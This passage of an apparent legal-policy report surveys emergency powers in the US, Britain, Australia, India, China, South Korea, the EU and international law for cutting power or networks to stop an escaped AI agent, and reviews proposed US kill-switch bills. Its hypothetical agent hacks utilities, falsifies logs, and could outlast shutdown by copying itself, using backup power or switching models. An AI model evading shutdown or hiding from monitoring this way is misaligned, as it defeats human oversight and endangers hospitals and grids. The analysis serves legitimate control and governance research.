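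The Michigan case also shows that an emergency order can achieve its purpose before a court strikes it down, because the plant ran past its retirement date in the meantime. The section protects companies from environmental penalties when they comply, even if a court later sets the order aside. But a utility that disconnected a data center would worry more about a breach-of-contract suit, which that protection doesn't cover.

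In October 2026 the Energy Department issued an emergency order concerning data centers. Combs (2026), in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*, reports that it authorized a grid operator to direct "large-load customers" to backup power if needed. This moves data centers from the public supply to their own generators or batteries, which leaves more electricity for everyone else while the computers keep running. It would make it harder for officials to stop a dangerous AI system, because the system would then run on power that the utility doesn't control.

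Section 215A of the Federal Power Act, which Congress added in 2015, comes closer to what officials would need. It applies to a "grid security emergency", which covers physical attacks on the grid, geomagnetic storms, and malicious acts that use electronic communication and could disrupt the devices or networks essential to the grid's reliability. Once the President identifies the emergency in writing, the Secretary of Energy may order whatever emergency measures he judges necessary to protect or restore the reliability of critical electric infrastructure, again without notice or a hearing. An order can bind the owners, operators and users of that infrastructure. It expires after 15 days unless the President finds that the emergency continues and the Secretary reissues it.

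The agent in the Brown scenario has broken into utilities, so this section might apply. If engineers found it inside a control room's computers, the President could declare that a disruption was imminent, and the Secretary could order the local utility to disconnect the data center the attack was coming from. Lawyers would argue over whether an act can be "malicious" when no person intended it, but most judges would probably defer to the President while an attack on the grid was under way. The President could not use the section if the agent had broken into only hospitals and banks, however much harm the agent was doing.

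States mostly regulate ordinary retail electricity service, and their utility commissions approve the terms on which a utility may disconnect a customer. Those terms cover unpaid bills and hazards such as dangerous wiring, for which a utility can often cut power immediately. A utility might stretch "hazard" to cover a customer's software, but it would be taking a legal risk on a question it has no expertise to judge.

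Texas has gone furthest toward making large customers easy to disconnect. Its Senate Bill 6, enacted in June 2025, directs regulators to set standards for disconnecting large power users, including data centers, during grid emergencies, according to Particle News' *States and Grid Operators Advance Emergency Cutoffs for AI Data Centers*. The law targets customers with demand of 75 megawatts or more. New ones must install equipment that lets the utility cut them off when the grid operator is shedding load, the last step before an uncontrolled blackout. In a less severe shortage, the operator can have the utility tell them to reduce their demand or run on backup generation.

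The remote-disconnect equipment in Texas could matter more than the legal power that goes with it. After a shortage is declared, the utility can use it to cut off a large data center without the customer's help. The same equipment would work just as well against a rogue AI, and Texas would only need a law allowing that use. But the current law leaves out sites below 75 megawatts, and the firm in the Brown scenario rents space in a shared data center that could easily be smaller than that.

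Other grid operators are considering similar measures. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states, proposed that some new data centers should have no guarantee of service in an emergency, and technology groups and several governors objected. The Southwest Power Pool, which covers much of the Great Plains, signaled it would expand programs under which its biggest customers cut their use. These rules exist to balance supply and demand, and an operator can invoke them when the grid is short of power. A runaway AI would not normally cause a shortage.

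Law and organization limit the speed of a shutdown much more than physical constraints do. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) recounts a 2026 event in which data centers in PJM's territory dropped about three gigawatts of demand within seconds, without an order.

### Networks

Disconnecting the firm's machines from the internet would keep the agent from reaching its victims and preserve the evidence on the machines' disks. The broadest federal power over networks is section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, now 47 U.S.C. 606. If the President proclaims a national emergency, or a state of "public peril or disaster", and thinks it necessary for national security or defense, he can close radio stations and certain other transmitting devices. He can close a "facility or station for wire communication" only if he proclaims a state or threat of war involving the United States. Congress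 added the wire provision in January 1942, a few weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor. In both cases the government can also take control of the equipment and has to pay the owners just compensation.

Data centers connect to the internet mainly by fiber-optic cable, which the Communications Act counts as wire communication. To use section 706 of the act against those connections, the President would therefore need a threat of war, and an American firm's malfunctioning software would hardly qualify. A proclamation would be easier to defend if a foreign government had stolen the AI agent and used it to attack US utilities. The President could sign it in minutes and it would reach carriers, which makes section 706 the fastest and least targeted US power over networks. The section predates the internet, and how far it applies to modern network operators, exchanges and cloud companies is unsettled.

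A second arrangement covers only mobile phones. After the July 2005 bombings in London, authorities in New York cut mobile service in several road tunnels, fearing that someone might use a phone as a detonator. Because that decision was uncoordinated, the federal government adopted Standard Operating Procedure 303 in 2006 to coordinate future shutdowns. Under the procedure, a state's homeland security adviser or a Department of Homeland Security official decides that service should stop in, for example, a tunnel or a whole metropolitan area. The department's National Coordinating Center for Communications checks that the request is genuine by asking a prepared series of questions, passes it to the carriers, and later handles the restoration of service.

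Most of what the public knows about the procedure comes from a lawsuit over its secrecy. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, requested the text in 2012, and the department withheld nearly all of it. A district judge ordered its release in 2013. The federal appeals court in Washington reversed that order in 2015, holding that the government may withhold a law-enforcement document when disclosure could endanger people, even if it can't identify them in advance. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2016. The courts did not decide whether a shutdown under the procedure would be lawful.

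SOP 303 would be almost no use against a system in a data center with a fiber connection. Its administrative design is more promising because it names who can request a shutdown, gives carriers one office to trust, and provides a way to recognize fake requests, which is important if a capable AI might impersonate officials. No comparable procedure is publicly known for data centers or internet carriers.

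Congress considered but did not enact a broader network power. In June 2010 Senators Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper introduced the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act. It would have let the President declare a national cyber emergency, after which a new office in the Department of Homeland Security would have ordered emergency measures at critical infrastructure companies. The measures had to be the least disruptive ones feasible and would have expired after 30 days unless the President renewed them. Critics called the bill an "internet kill switch". The sponsors replied that section 706 already gave the President a cruder power and that their bill would refine it, and the text supported them. The bill passed committee but never got a floor vote. After Egypt's government shut down most of the country's internet in January 2011, the senators introduced a version that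 expressly denied the President any authority to shut down the internet, which also failed.

Even if officials had clear power to disconnect a site, cutting off the data center that runs an agent's model may not stop the agent. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, explains in *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that an agent consists of a language model and a "harness", the small program that feeds the model instructions and carries out its choices. The harness may run on one computer while the model runs in another company's data center. If officials cut off that data center, the harness can send its requests to a different model, possibly one in China. Nguyen puts a harness at 20 to 30 lines of code and concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would be guaranteed to work. Officials would often settle for less than a guarantee, though. A replacement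 model costs money and requires an account, and a weaker model may not be able to continue a sophisticated attack.

### An order that no statute authorizes

A President might order a data center disconnected on constitutional authority alone if no statute authorized the order. The leading case on such orders is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman told his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to avert a strike. No statute authorized this, and the Supreme Court ruled against him six to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the President's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself.

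Lawyers now rely mainly on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, which sets out three situations. The President's power is greatest when he acts with Congress's express or implied authorization. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he has only his own constitutional powers, in a "zone of twilight" where the outcome may depend more on events than on theory. His power is at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against Congress's express or implied will, because a court can then uphold his action only by finding that Congress had no power over the matter.

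A disconnection order under section 215A, issued in response to a real threat to the grid, would belong in the first group. An order to cut a data center's power because its software is attacking hospitals probably belongs in the second. Congress has legislated in detail about emergency electricity, but always with supply in mind, and its silence about runaway software does not seem to signal opposition. The government would cite *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), in which the Court said that Congress can't anticipate every situation and that its failure to delegate a specific power does not always mean disapproval.

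An order to close the fiber connections looks harder for the President to defend. Congress allowed the closing of wire facilities only in war or under threat of war, so an order without either would fall close to Jackson's third group. The data center's lawyers would add that Congress declined to pass a broader power in 2010. This is weaker evidence than the steel companies had, because the 2010 bill died without a vote, whereas in 1947 Congress considered letting the government seize plants in labor disputes and chose another remedy. In either case, the President could also claim a duty to repel sudden attacks, which the Court recognized during the Civil War. That claim would be much stronger if a foreign state were directing the system.

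Truman kept the mills for almost eight weeks. The day after the seizure, a judge refused the companies' request for a restraining order. Another judge ruled for them on April 29, but an appeals court put that ruling on hold, and the government gave up the mills only after the Supreme Court ruled against it on June 2. Disconnecting a data center would take far less time, so an illegal shutdown order could achieve its purpose before a court struck it down, if the recipient obeyed.

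Obeying an emergency order can expose the recipient to liability, though. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Supreme Court held a navy captain personally liable for seizing a ship on presidential instructions that went beyond what Congress had allowed. Officials today have much more protection from such suits. A utility or carrier that broke its contracts to follow an order that no statute authorized would need a court to excuse the breach, and its lawyers would probably want the order in writing before cutting off service.

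### Would officials simply act first?

Colgan and colleagues conclude that if officials had to stop an escaped AI system by cutting its electricity, "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law." They identify five ways an order to cut the power could fail, including difficulty finding where the agent is physically running, backup power that can outlast a disconnection, and legal and institutional uncertainties. According to Heatmap News, power grid law has no provision for urgently disconnecting an industrial facility because of something it is doing to people thousands of miles away.

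Colgan and colleagues think that if private companies refuse to act, the government's realistic option is to go to court, with cutting off grid power as a weak backstop. Heatmap News warns that a court order could take long enough for the agent to copy itself elsewhere. The Brown finding covers only US authority over places that run American frontier models.

Many people would expect the law to matter little in a civilizational emergency, and Colgan and colleagues largely agree. On this view, if an AI were about to black out the East Coast, the President would call the utility's chief executive, the utility would open the breakers, and the lawyers would argue about it later. The steel seizure suggests that they might argue for weeks. Colgan and colleagues built their scenario around a moderately capable agent because legal obstacles would delay a response in that case. The agent is stealing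 money and collecting passwords, nobody has died, and the data-center tenant insists that nothing is wrong. A President has little reason to risk a constitutional fight over that, and a data-center manager has even less reason to disconnect a customer on a stranger's word.

This reply is convincing about how people would behave, but the case for a faster power depends on how much harm the delay would do, which the reply leaves open. If the agent goes on collecting consulting fees for three more days while investigators gather evidence for a judge, several hundred organizations lose money, and they can sue the firm to get it back. Ordinary law routinely handles slow, expensive wrongs like this. But the agent also holds passwords to utilities. If it uses them on the second night, officials will have spent the hours when stopping it was least disruptive on paperwork, and they will have to decide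 whether to cut power or networks across a region while the grid is already failing.

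## Emergency powers in other countries and across borders

An American official who wanted a data center disconnected would have to rely on laws about fraud, electricity shortages or war. Officials in some other countries have broader powers. In the UK, the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* lets the government write temporary laws during an emergency, and the *Communications Act 2003* lets it suspend a network. Australia's *Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2026) lets a government agency step in when a company cannot or will not deal with a cyberattack. The European Union and South Korea have powers over AI itself, but these are slow to use or vaguely defined.

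Amendments that took effect in January 2026 changed the article numbers in China's Cybersecurity Law. The table uses the new numbers, following CSET's translation (2025).

| Power | Who decides | Trigger | Time limit | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: Civil Contingencies Act 2004, Part 2 | The King on ministers' advice, or a senior minister if that would cause serious delay | An emergency threatening serious damage to welfare, the environment or security, and an urgent need for new rules | 30 days, or seven days after reaching Parliament unless both Houses approve | Parliament and the courts |
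| UK: Communications Act 2003, section 132 | Secretary of State, acting through the regulator Ofcom | Reasonable grounds to think it necessary for public safety, public health or national security | None, unless the direction sets one | Representations to Ofcom afterward; appeal to a tribunal |
| EU: AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | A restriction or withdrawal is "necessary and appropriate" | None | A hearing for the provider; EU courts |
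| China: Cybersecurity Law, Article 60 | State Council (the cabinet) | A need to protect national security and public order, or a major sudden incident | "Temporary", with no number of days | None in the article |
| South Korea: Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, Article 60 | Head of any central government agency | A need to prevent imminent harm to life or body | None | The recipient may refuse for "good cause" |
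| India: telecom suspension rules, 2024 | Home secretary of the national or a state government | Public emergency or public safety | 15 days per order | A committee of senior officials within five working days; the courts |
| Australia: Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, Part 3A | Home affairs minister | A serious incident affecting critical infrastructure, where existing regulation is inadequate | 20 days, with fresh authorizations possible | Report to a parliamentary committee; limited court review |

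### Broad powers in Britain, India and China

Suppose the hacking agent that Colgan and colleagues imagined were running in a data center outside London and had broken into British hospitals and power companies. A senior minister could make regulations that night ordering the operator to disconnect the machines. She would have to be satisfied that an emergency had begun or was about to, that new rules were necessary and urgent, and that waiting for the King's formal approval would cause serious delay. Disruption of health services, energy or communications can count as an emergency if it threatens serious damage to human welfare in the UK, even when the cause is abroad.

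The regulations can do almost anything an act of Parliament could. They can override existing laws, let officials give orders orally and authorize them to confiscate property without compensation. If ministers can't check whether an existing law covers the situation without risking serious delay, the act lets them make a new rule that does the same thing, a power American officials don't have.

The penalties might not deter a large cloud company, though, because breaking the regulations can bring at most three months in prison and a fine in the lower courts. If Parliament is away, it normally has to reconvene within five days. The regulations' expiry does not undo what officials have already done under them. No British government had used this part of the act by 2020, when ministers relied on other laws to handle Covid-19. Nobody knows how long civil servants would need to draft regulations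 about an AI system in the middle of the night.

Section 132 of the Communications Act is probably quicker. If the Secretary of State directs it to, Ofcom must suspend or restrict a company's right to provide a network, a service or associated facilities. The order normally takes effect when the company receives notice, and the company can argue its case only afterward. A provider that ignores the suspension or restriction commits an offense under section 133.

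This power applies to companies that provide communications, and a firm that only rents out servers may not count as one. Officials might then have to suspend the carrier that connects the data center, which could cut off the carrier's other customers. Ofcom can make the suspended provider compensate its customers, so a carrier could have to pay for an emergency it didn't cause. British export controls might also cover AI models, but Mondaq notes that they would not directly stop a British company from using British technology. One MP has proposed an explicit power to shut down an AI system or the data center running it.

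India has far more practice at telecom shutdowns, mostly during unrest. It replaced its 2017 suspension rules in November 2024, after passing a new telecommunications act. The home secretary, a civil servant in India, normally makes the decision. If the home secretary unavoidably cannot, a less senior official can issue the order, but it lapses unless the home secretary confirms it within 24 hours. The order must name the area and give reasons.

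Several of these limits come from the Supreme Court's 2020 ruling in *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India*. In August 2019 the government cut off phone and internet service in Jammu and Kashmir as it ended the region's special constitutional status. Anuradha Bhasin, executive editor of the *Kashmir Times*, sued because journalists there could not work. The court held that the constitution protects speech and trade over the internet. It ruled that the government must publish suspension orders so that people can challenge them, that indefinite suspensions are unlawful, and that officials must review each suspension every seven days. The government added the 15-day limit later in 2020.

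In its ruling, the court told officials in Kashmir to review their orders but did not restore service itself, and high-speed mobile internet returned only in February 2021. The 15-day limit doesn't prevent officials from issuing one order after another, and everyone on the review committee works for the executive. The same problem could arise in an AI emergency, since officials who can't prove that an agent is gone will be tempted to renew the shutdown.

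Article 60 of China's Cybersecurity Law (Article 58 before the amendments) allows temporary "restrictions on network communications" in specified regions, but only if the State Council decides on or approves them. The law sets no maximum duration, and such restrictions can last a long time. Before the law existed, authorities cut most of Xinjiang off from the internet for about ten months after riots in July 2009. A regional cutoff would be a very blunt response to a problem at one data center. Article 57 suits a single site much better because it lets officials responding to a cybersecurity incident require network operators to take technical measures to keep the harm from spreading.

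### Powers over AI in South Korea and the European Union

South Korean law provides for an "emergency shutdown", which means halting an AI system or the services it provides. The head of any central agency can request one from a developer, provider or user, who must comply unless there is good cause not to. The only grounds are imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, such as those of patients or a power plant's workers. An agent that was only stealing money would not meet this condition.

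Perez doubts that the power would work in a real emergency, because it belongs to the whole central government and no particular institution is responsible for using it. An agency might also send its request to a firm that can't carry it out, because the science minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function. South Korea's newer AI act, in force since January 2026, funds research into how emergency shutdown might work, which suggests the government doesn't think it has solved the problem.

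The EU's power covers general-purpose models, the kind that companies build many products on. The Commission can ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Although the law calls this a request, a provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission usually gives the provider at least ten days to respond before acting, but it can skip this step in urgent cases.

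This might be the strongest AI-specific power in force anywhere against a company such as Anthropic, but it is a power over products. If a model had copied itself onto stolen servers, nobody would be offering that copy for sale, so withdrawing the model from the European market would not stop it. Mondaq also questions how EU authorities would use their powers against an AI hosted outside Europe.

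The AI Act's "stop" button doesn't fill this gap, because no public authority can use it. Companies that supply high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, must build in a way for the customer's staff to halt them safely. National authorities can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a risky system, but the company may get up to 15 working days to comply. That delay is reasonable for a biased hiring tool but too long for an agent inside a power company's computers, which could do its damage on the first day.

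### Australia's last-resort powers

Australia's approach is the most useful model for an escaped AI, although its parliament had cyberattacks in mind. CISO2CISO's *Responding to Serious Cyber Security Incidents* (2022) reproduces the main provisions. The home affairs minister must be satisfied that an incident has occurred, is occurring or is imminent, and that it has affected or is likely to affect a critical infrastructure asset. There must also be a material risk of serious harm to the country's stability, defence or security, and existing regulatory systems must be unable to deal with the incident effectively. The definition of a cyber incident covers events and circumstances as well as deliberate acts, so officials would not need to prove that someone intended fraud, whereas American prosecutors might have to.

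The minister can then authorize three kinds of measure. An information direction requires a company to hand over information. An action direction requires it to do or stop doing something. An intervention request asks the government's cyber agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, to act directly on the company's computers.

Intervention is the last resort. According to Lander & Rogers, an Australian law firm, the government may intervene only if the company is unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps, and the Prime Minister and the defence minister must both agree. The home affairs minister must make the decision personally, according to the contents list in the Federal Register of Legislation. These conditions would work well in the Brown scenario. The minister could order the firm to produce its logs, order the data-center operator to disconnect the firm's machines, and send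 in the agency if the operator refused.

These powers would not help much at two in the morning if the only evidence was one hospital's complaint, because the minister would still need grounds for believing that the harm was serious enough, and someone would have to reach three cabinet ministers before the agency could intervene. The courts have a smaller role than usual because the act exempts these decisions from the main judicial-review statute, though people can still bring constitutional challenges. According to the Cyber Policy Portal, an older power in section 32 of the act lets the minister direct an operator where there is a risk of conduct "prejudicial to security". That power is too slow for an emergency because it requires a security assessment and an attempt to negotiate.

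An amending act added a schedule on managing the consequences of incidents and extended the minister's power to give directions beyond cyberattacks to other serious incidents (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024). This might matter if an AI caused a crisis without breaking into anything, for example by giving bad instructions to systems that relied on it.

### Forty instruments and seven binding ones

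Perez surveyed forty instruments for governing AI, including statutes, international agreements, technical standards and companies' own safety policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something or be able to stop it: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese rules on AI services, South Korea's two framework acts and Vietnam's AI law. None fully specifies how the parties should coordinate a stop, what evidence they must preserve, or when the system may resume.

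Most of the seven have little to do with runaway systems. California's act requires a company to revoke a customer's license within 96 hours if the customer has modified the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated. The Chinese rules mainly control information. They let regulators suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the circumstances are serious. Perez finds that only the EU act, the older Korean act and the Vietnamese law provide a way to stop a running AI system. He considers Vietnam's law the most complete in assigning responsibility. After a serious incident there, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and a government agency can require them to do so.

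Seven in 40 makes the gap look somewhat larger than it is. Thirteen of the 40 are American state laws on companion chatbots, which exist to protect distressed users and would be unlikely to contain an emergency stop power. Without them, the count is seven out of 27. Perez also left out general emergency laws, so British and Australian officials have more power than his survey suggests.

His point about evidence is harder to answer. Under the EU act, a business must suspend a high-risk system it uses if it has reason to think the system is dangerous, but it depends on the supplier's instructions and has no independent way to find out. In the Brown scenario, the firm's falsified logs would give it no reason to suspend anything. Perez finds only two triggers that concern the risk itself and don't depend on the company's own judgment: South Korea's trigger of imminent harm to life or body, and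 Vietnam's transitional power over systems that were already running when its law took effect.

Perez also identifies six places to stop an AI agent, from the model to the electricity supply. None of the forty instruments covers the servers a deployment runs on, the chips or the power. He therefore wants emergency laws that let the responsible agency give orders to compute providers and other infrastructure companies. Each order would be short-term and renewable and would set the conditions for restarting the system.

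### When the system is running abroad

All these powers are much weaker if the agent is running in another country. A state may not enforce its laws on another state's territory without permission, a rule the Permanent Court of International Justice set out in the *Lotus* case in 1927. If Australian officials remotely disabled servers in Frankfurt, Germany could complain that they had violated its sovereignty. Governments disagree about how far this rule extends to computers. The British government has argued that sovereignty alone does not forbid every unauthorized cyber operation, while France and Germany take a stricter view.

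Australia could ask Germany to act, or to let Australian officials act. Under Article 20 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state that gives valid consent can't complain about conduct within the limits of that consent. The articles, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, are not a treaty, but courts treat much of them as customary law. The German government would have to consent, since a data-center manager cannot waive the country's sovereignty. The manager could still choose to shut down his own machines at an Australian official's request.

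A host government that consents to a shutdown still needs authority under its own law to carry it out. If the data center were in Virginia, an American government that wanted to help Australia would still need a court order or a statute to make the operator comply. International cooperation can also take a long time to arrange. In January 2021 authorities in eight countries jointly took over the servers behind Emotet, a network of infected computers, but German police had been investigating it since 2018. Perez cites the voluntary coalition of companies and internet bodies that worked to contain the Conficker worm of 2008. One participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do."

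If the host government refuses, the victim state might turn to countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that a state may take to make another state stop breaking international law. They must be proportionate to the injury and reversible where possible, and they cannot involve force. The victim must also call on the other state to stop. Normally the victim must give notice and offer to negotiate too, but it can skip the notice and the offer when it needs to act urgently to protect its rights.

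This works if a foreign government is directing the AI. The argument is harder to make if the agent has escaped from a private company, because its attacks are not acts of the state where the servers are. The victim state would have to argue that the host state broke the law by doing nothing. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. Once Australia had identified the building and asked for help, the host state's refusal could breach this duty.

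That argument has limits. In 2015, a UN group of government experts listed a similar expectation about cyberattacks as a voluntary norm, and governments still disagree about whether it is binding. A host that was honestly trying to find the agent but failing would probably have done nothing wrong, so countermeasures against it would be unlawful when it most needed help.

### The plea of necessity

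Necessity is the best fit for a runaway AI because it doesn't depend on anyone having done wrong. Under Article 25 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state can excuse a breach of international law if the breach was the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. The breach must also not seriously impair an essential interest of the state it affects or of the international community. The plea fails if the state contributed to the emergency, or if the obligation it breached excludes necessity as an excuse.

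The closest precedent may be Britain's bombing of an oil tanker. In March 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, a privately owned ship registered in Liberia, ran aground outside British territorial waters and began to pollute the coast. Britain waited ten days while salvage attempts and other less drastic measures failed, then bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. Liberia had not attacked anyone, and no state protested the bombing. The International Law Commission cites the case in its commentary on Article 25, which covers necessity.

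Hungary argued at the International Court of Justice that necessity excused it for abandoning a joint dam project with Czechoslovakia, which it feared would damage the environment. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997), the court accepted that necessity was part of customary law but rejected the argument because Hungary had not shown a real and imminent peril, had other ways to protect itself and had helped bring the situation about. A state that disabled foreign servers because a model might someday become dangerous would probably lose for the same reasons.

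The commission's commentary allows the plea despite some uncertainty about the future if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly established the peril. This standard is fairly generous to an official with incomplete information, but the hospital's complaint alone would not meet it. The official would have to show that the agent was in the foreign data center, that it was about to cause grave harm, and that asking the host would not have worked in time. If the same data center supported the host country's own hospitals, the victim country's plea might fail because a shutdown could impair an essential interest.

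Lawyers would also argue about whether the United States had contributed to the emergency. The commission meant a substantial contribution, so the United States might still be able to plead necessity even though an American company built the model. The host country would have a better argument against the plea if the US government had tested the model and approved its release. Even if the plea succeeded, the United States might still have to pay for the damage.

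Investors sued Argentina over measures it took during its 2001 economic collapse, and international tribunals reached opposite conclusions about whether necessity excused them. A government deciding in an emergency could not know how a tribunal would rule, though it might reasonably consider protecting hospitals more important than the legal risk.

None of this permits a state to bomb a data center in another country. Necessity cannot excuse aggression, and Britain's bombing of an abandoned wreck at sea is not a precedent for attacking foreign territory. A state could use force in self-defense against an armed attack, but it's unsettled whether an AI with no government behind it can commit one.

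### The Security Council and international networks

The UN Security Council could order every member state to disconnect a system if it first found a threat to international peace. Article 41 of the UN Charter lets it impose measures short of force, including the "complete or partial interruption" of communications. The Council has taken a broad view of what counts as a threat, and in 2014 it described the Ebola outbreak in West Africa as one. An AI that was breaking into hospitals in dozens of countries could surely qualify.

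The UN Security Council can act within days when its members agree. It imposed sanctions on Iraq four days after the invasion of Kuwait in August 1990. But a resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the UK or the United States. If the agent were running in the United States or China, that country's government could veto a resolution its own companies would have to comply with, and it would probably prefer to act alone.

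Member states also need domestic law to carry out the resolution. In the United States, section 5 of the UN Participation Act of 1945 lets the President cut communications between the country and a foreign country, or people in it, to enforce a decision under Article 41. Unlike section 706, it does not depend on a threat of war. It covers only communications with foreign countries, so it would not stop an agent in Virginia from attacking a hospital in Ohio.

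A state that can't reach the foreign servers can still disconnect itself from them. Article 34 of the constitution of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, preserves each member's right to cut off private communications that appear dangerous to its security, in accordance with its own law. Article 35 lets a member suspend international service, generally or only on certain routes, provided it immediately notifies the other members. Under Article 36, members accept no responsibility to users for the resulting losses.

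These rights need nobody's consent, which makes them the safest option under international law. Network operators and banks in Estonia blocked much foreign traffic in 2007 to withstand a wave of cyberattacks. An AI agent could get around such a block by sending its traffic through a third country or by using computers it had already taken over at home. Widening the block in response would cut citizens off from more foreign services.

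### Human-rights limits on shutdowns

Anyone ordering a large shutdown also has to consider the people it disconnects. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that binds most countries, protects the right to seek and receive information. Under Article 19, a state may restrict that right only by law, and only when necessary for a listed purpose such as national security, public health or the rights of others. The restriction must also be proportionate, which the UN Human Rights Committee takes to mean the least intrusive measure that would work.

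Governments have lost court cases over internet shutdowns solely because they lacked proper legal authority. Togo cut off the internet during protests in September 2017 and later argued that it was preventing unrest. In 2020 the court of the West African regional bloc ECOWAS ruled against Togo because no national law authorized the shutdown. Zimbabwe had a law, but in January 2019 its High Court found that the wrong minister had given the order. A hurried AI stop order could easily fail in the same way. The Commerce Department's unpublished letter about Fable would also be hard to reconcile with the legality test, since users couldn't read the order that ended their access. American courts don't apply the covenant directly, however.

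Necessity and proportionality have mattered most when an order aimed at a narrow target blocked much more. In *Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012), a Turkish court trying to block one website blocked all of Google Sites, the service that hosted it. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation, partly because the Turkish judges had not considered whether a narrower measure would be enough. In *Vladimir Kharitonov v. Russia* (2020), the same court ruled for a publisher whose site was blocked because it shared an internet address with a banned one.

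The tenants of a shared data center are in much the same position as Kharitonov. An order to disconnect only the firm's machines should pass these tests easily. To disconnect the whole building, officials would have to explain why the operator couldn't isolate the firm. They might be able to do so if the agent had taken over the building's control systems. Cutting off a region would be very hard to justify. The UN human rights office concluded in a 2022 report that blanket internet shutdowns inherently have unacceptable consequences.

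The same report recommends that a court or another independent body authorize any shutdown in advance, and that the government tell the public and the telecom companies beforehand. Prior authorization is often practical, because judges can approve a narrow order by telephone. Advance notice is riskier, because an adversarial AI could read the announcement and move elsewhere. The government could reasonably delay publishing the order until the machines were off.

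Human-rights law can also require a government to act. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights held that authorities must take reasonable steps when they know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life from another person's criminal acts. The court had police and violent criminals in mind. A hospital that had told the government an AI was attacking its ventilators could plausibly claim the same protection, but it would have to overcome the objection that an AI cannot commit a crime.

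Article 4 of the covenant lets a government suspend some rights, including freedom of expression, in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but only as far as the situation strictly requires. The government has to tell the other parties to the treaty what it has suspended and why. Cutting off a region might be strictly required on the first night, when nobody knows where the agent is running. If engineers trace it to one building two days later, the government would have to restore everyone else's connection.

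## Proposed shutdown laws

Legislators wrote most of the stop powers now in force for other emergencies, and in the summer of 2026 members of Congress began drafting some for AI. On July 23 Representatives Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The same day, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Both bills would let a cabinet secretary order a developer to stop a model. A third bill, the AI Emergency Button Act from Senator John Kennedy (R-Louisiana), would require companies to build a switch but let them decide when to use it.

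| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | AI Emergency Button Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Homeland Security secretary, after consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | Commerce secretary, after consulting an under secretary for AI security | The company |
| Trigger | A covered incident "has occurred" | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | The company's own judgment |
| What the government can order | Any proportionate step, from suspending one account to a full shutdown | Full or partial suspension of development, release or internal use | Nothing |
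| Review | Petition to the secretary within 48 hours; appeals court within 60 days | Hearing at the department; courts only after a final order | Does not arise |
| Expiry | None | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one, renewable | Does not arise |
| Restart | No rule | The secretary must lift the order once the developer meets its stated conditions | The company decides |

### The AI Kill Switch Act

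In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), Rep. Ted Lieu's office describes the bill mainly as requiring developers to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems. The bill would cover a system if developing it took more than $100 million of computing power at US cloud prices, and if the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Homeland Security secretary would write the detailed rules through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

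Under a separate emergency power, the secretary could issue a stop order after determining that a covered incident has occurred. One type of incident is conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. The other types, which do not require harm, are sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, a system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from monitoring, and a "loss-of-control scenario". The bill defines that scenario as a system pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by loosening its own safety restrictions or getting hold of its own weights.

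That is a much lower bar than the definitions experts use, because it doesn't require that a catastrophe be possible. A customer-service agent that learned to close complaints without resolving them would meet it, because the agent would be pursuing an unintended goal. No sensible secretary would shut down a frontier model over that, but if one did, the company's main defense would be that an order must be proportionate to the incident.

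A company that receives an order must carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and activity records, and warn users as far as it can. It has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the secretary hasn't answered within five days, the request is automatically denied. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington, but this doesn't automatically pause the order either.

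Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. The penalty would ruin a company earning the minimum $500 million a year, which takes in about $1.4 million a day from its system. A company earning $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day and could pay the penalty to keep its system running until a court ruled. The Attorney General could also ask a judge for an injunction, which would probably matter more to a company that size.

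The bill also excuses a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. If an off switch failed during an emergency, the company would apparently have a month to repair it before it owed anything.

### Tests, timing and infrastructure

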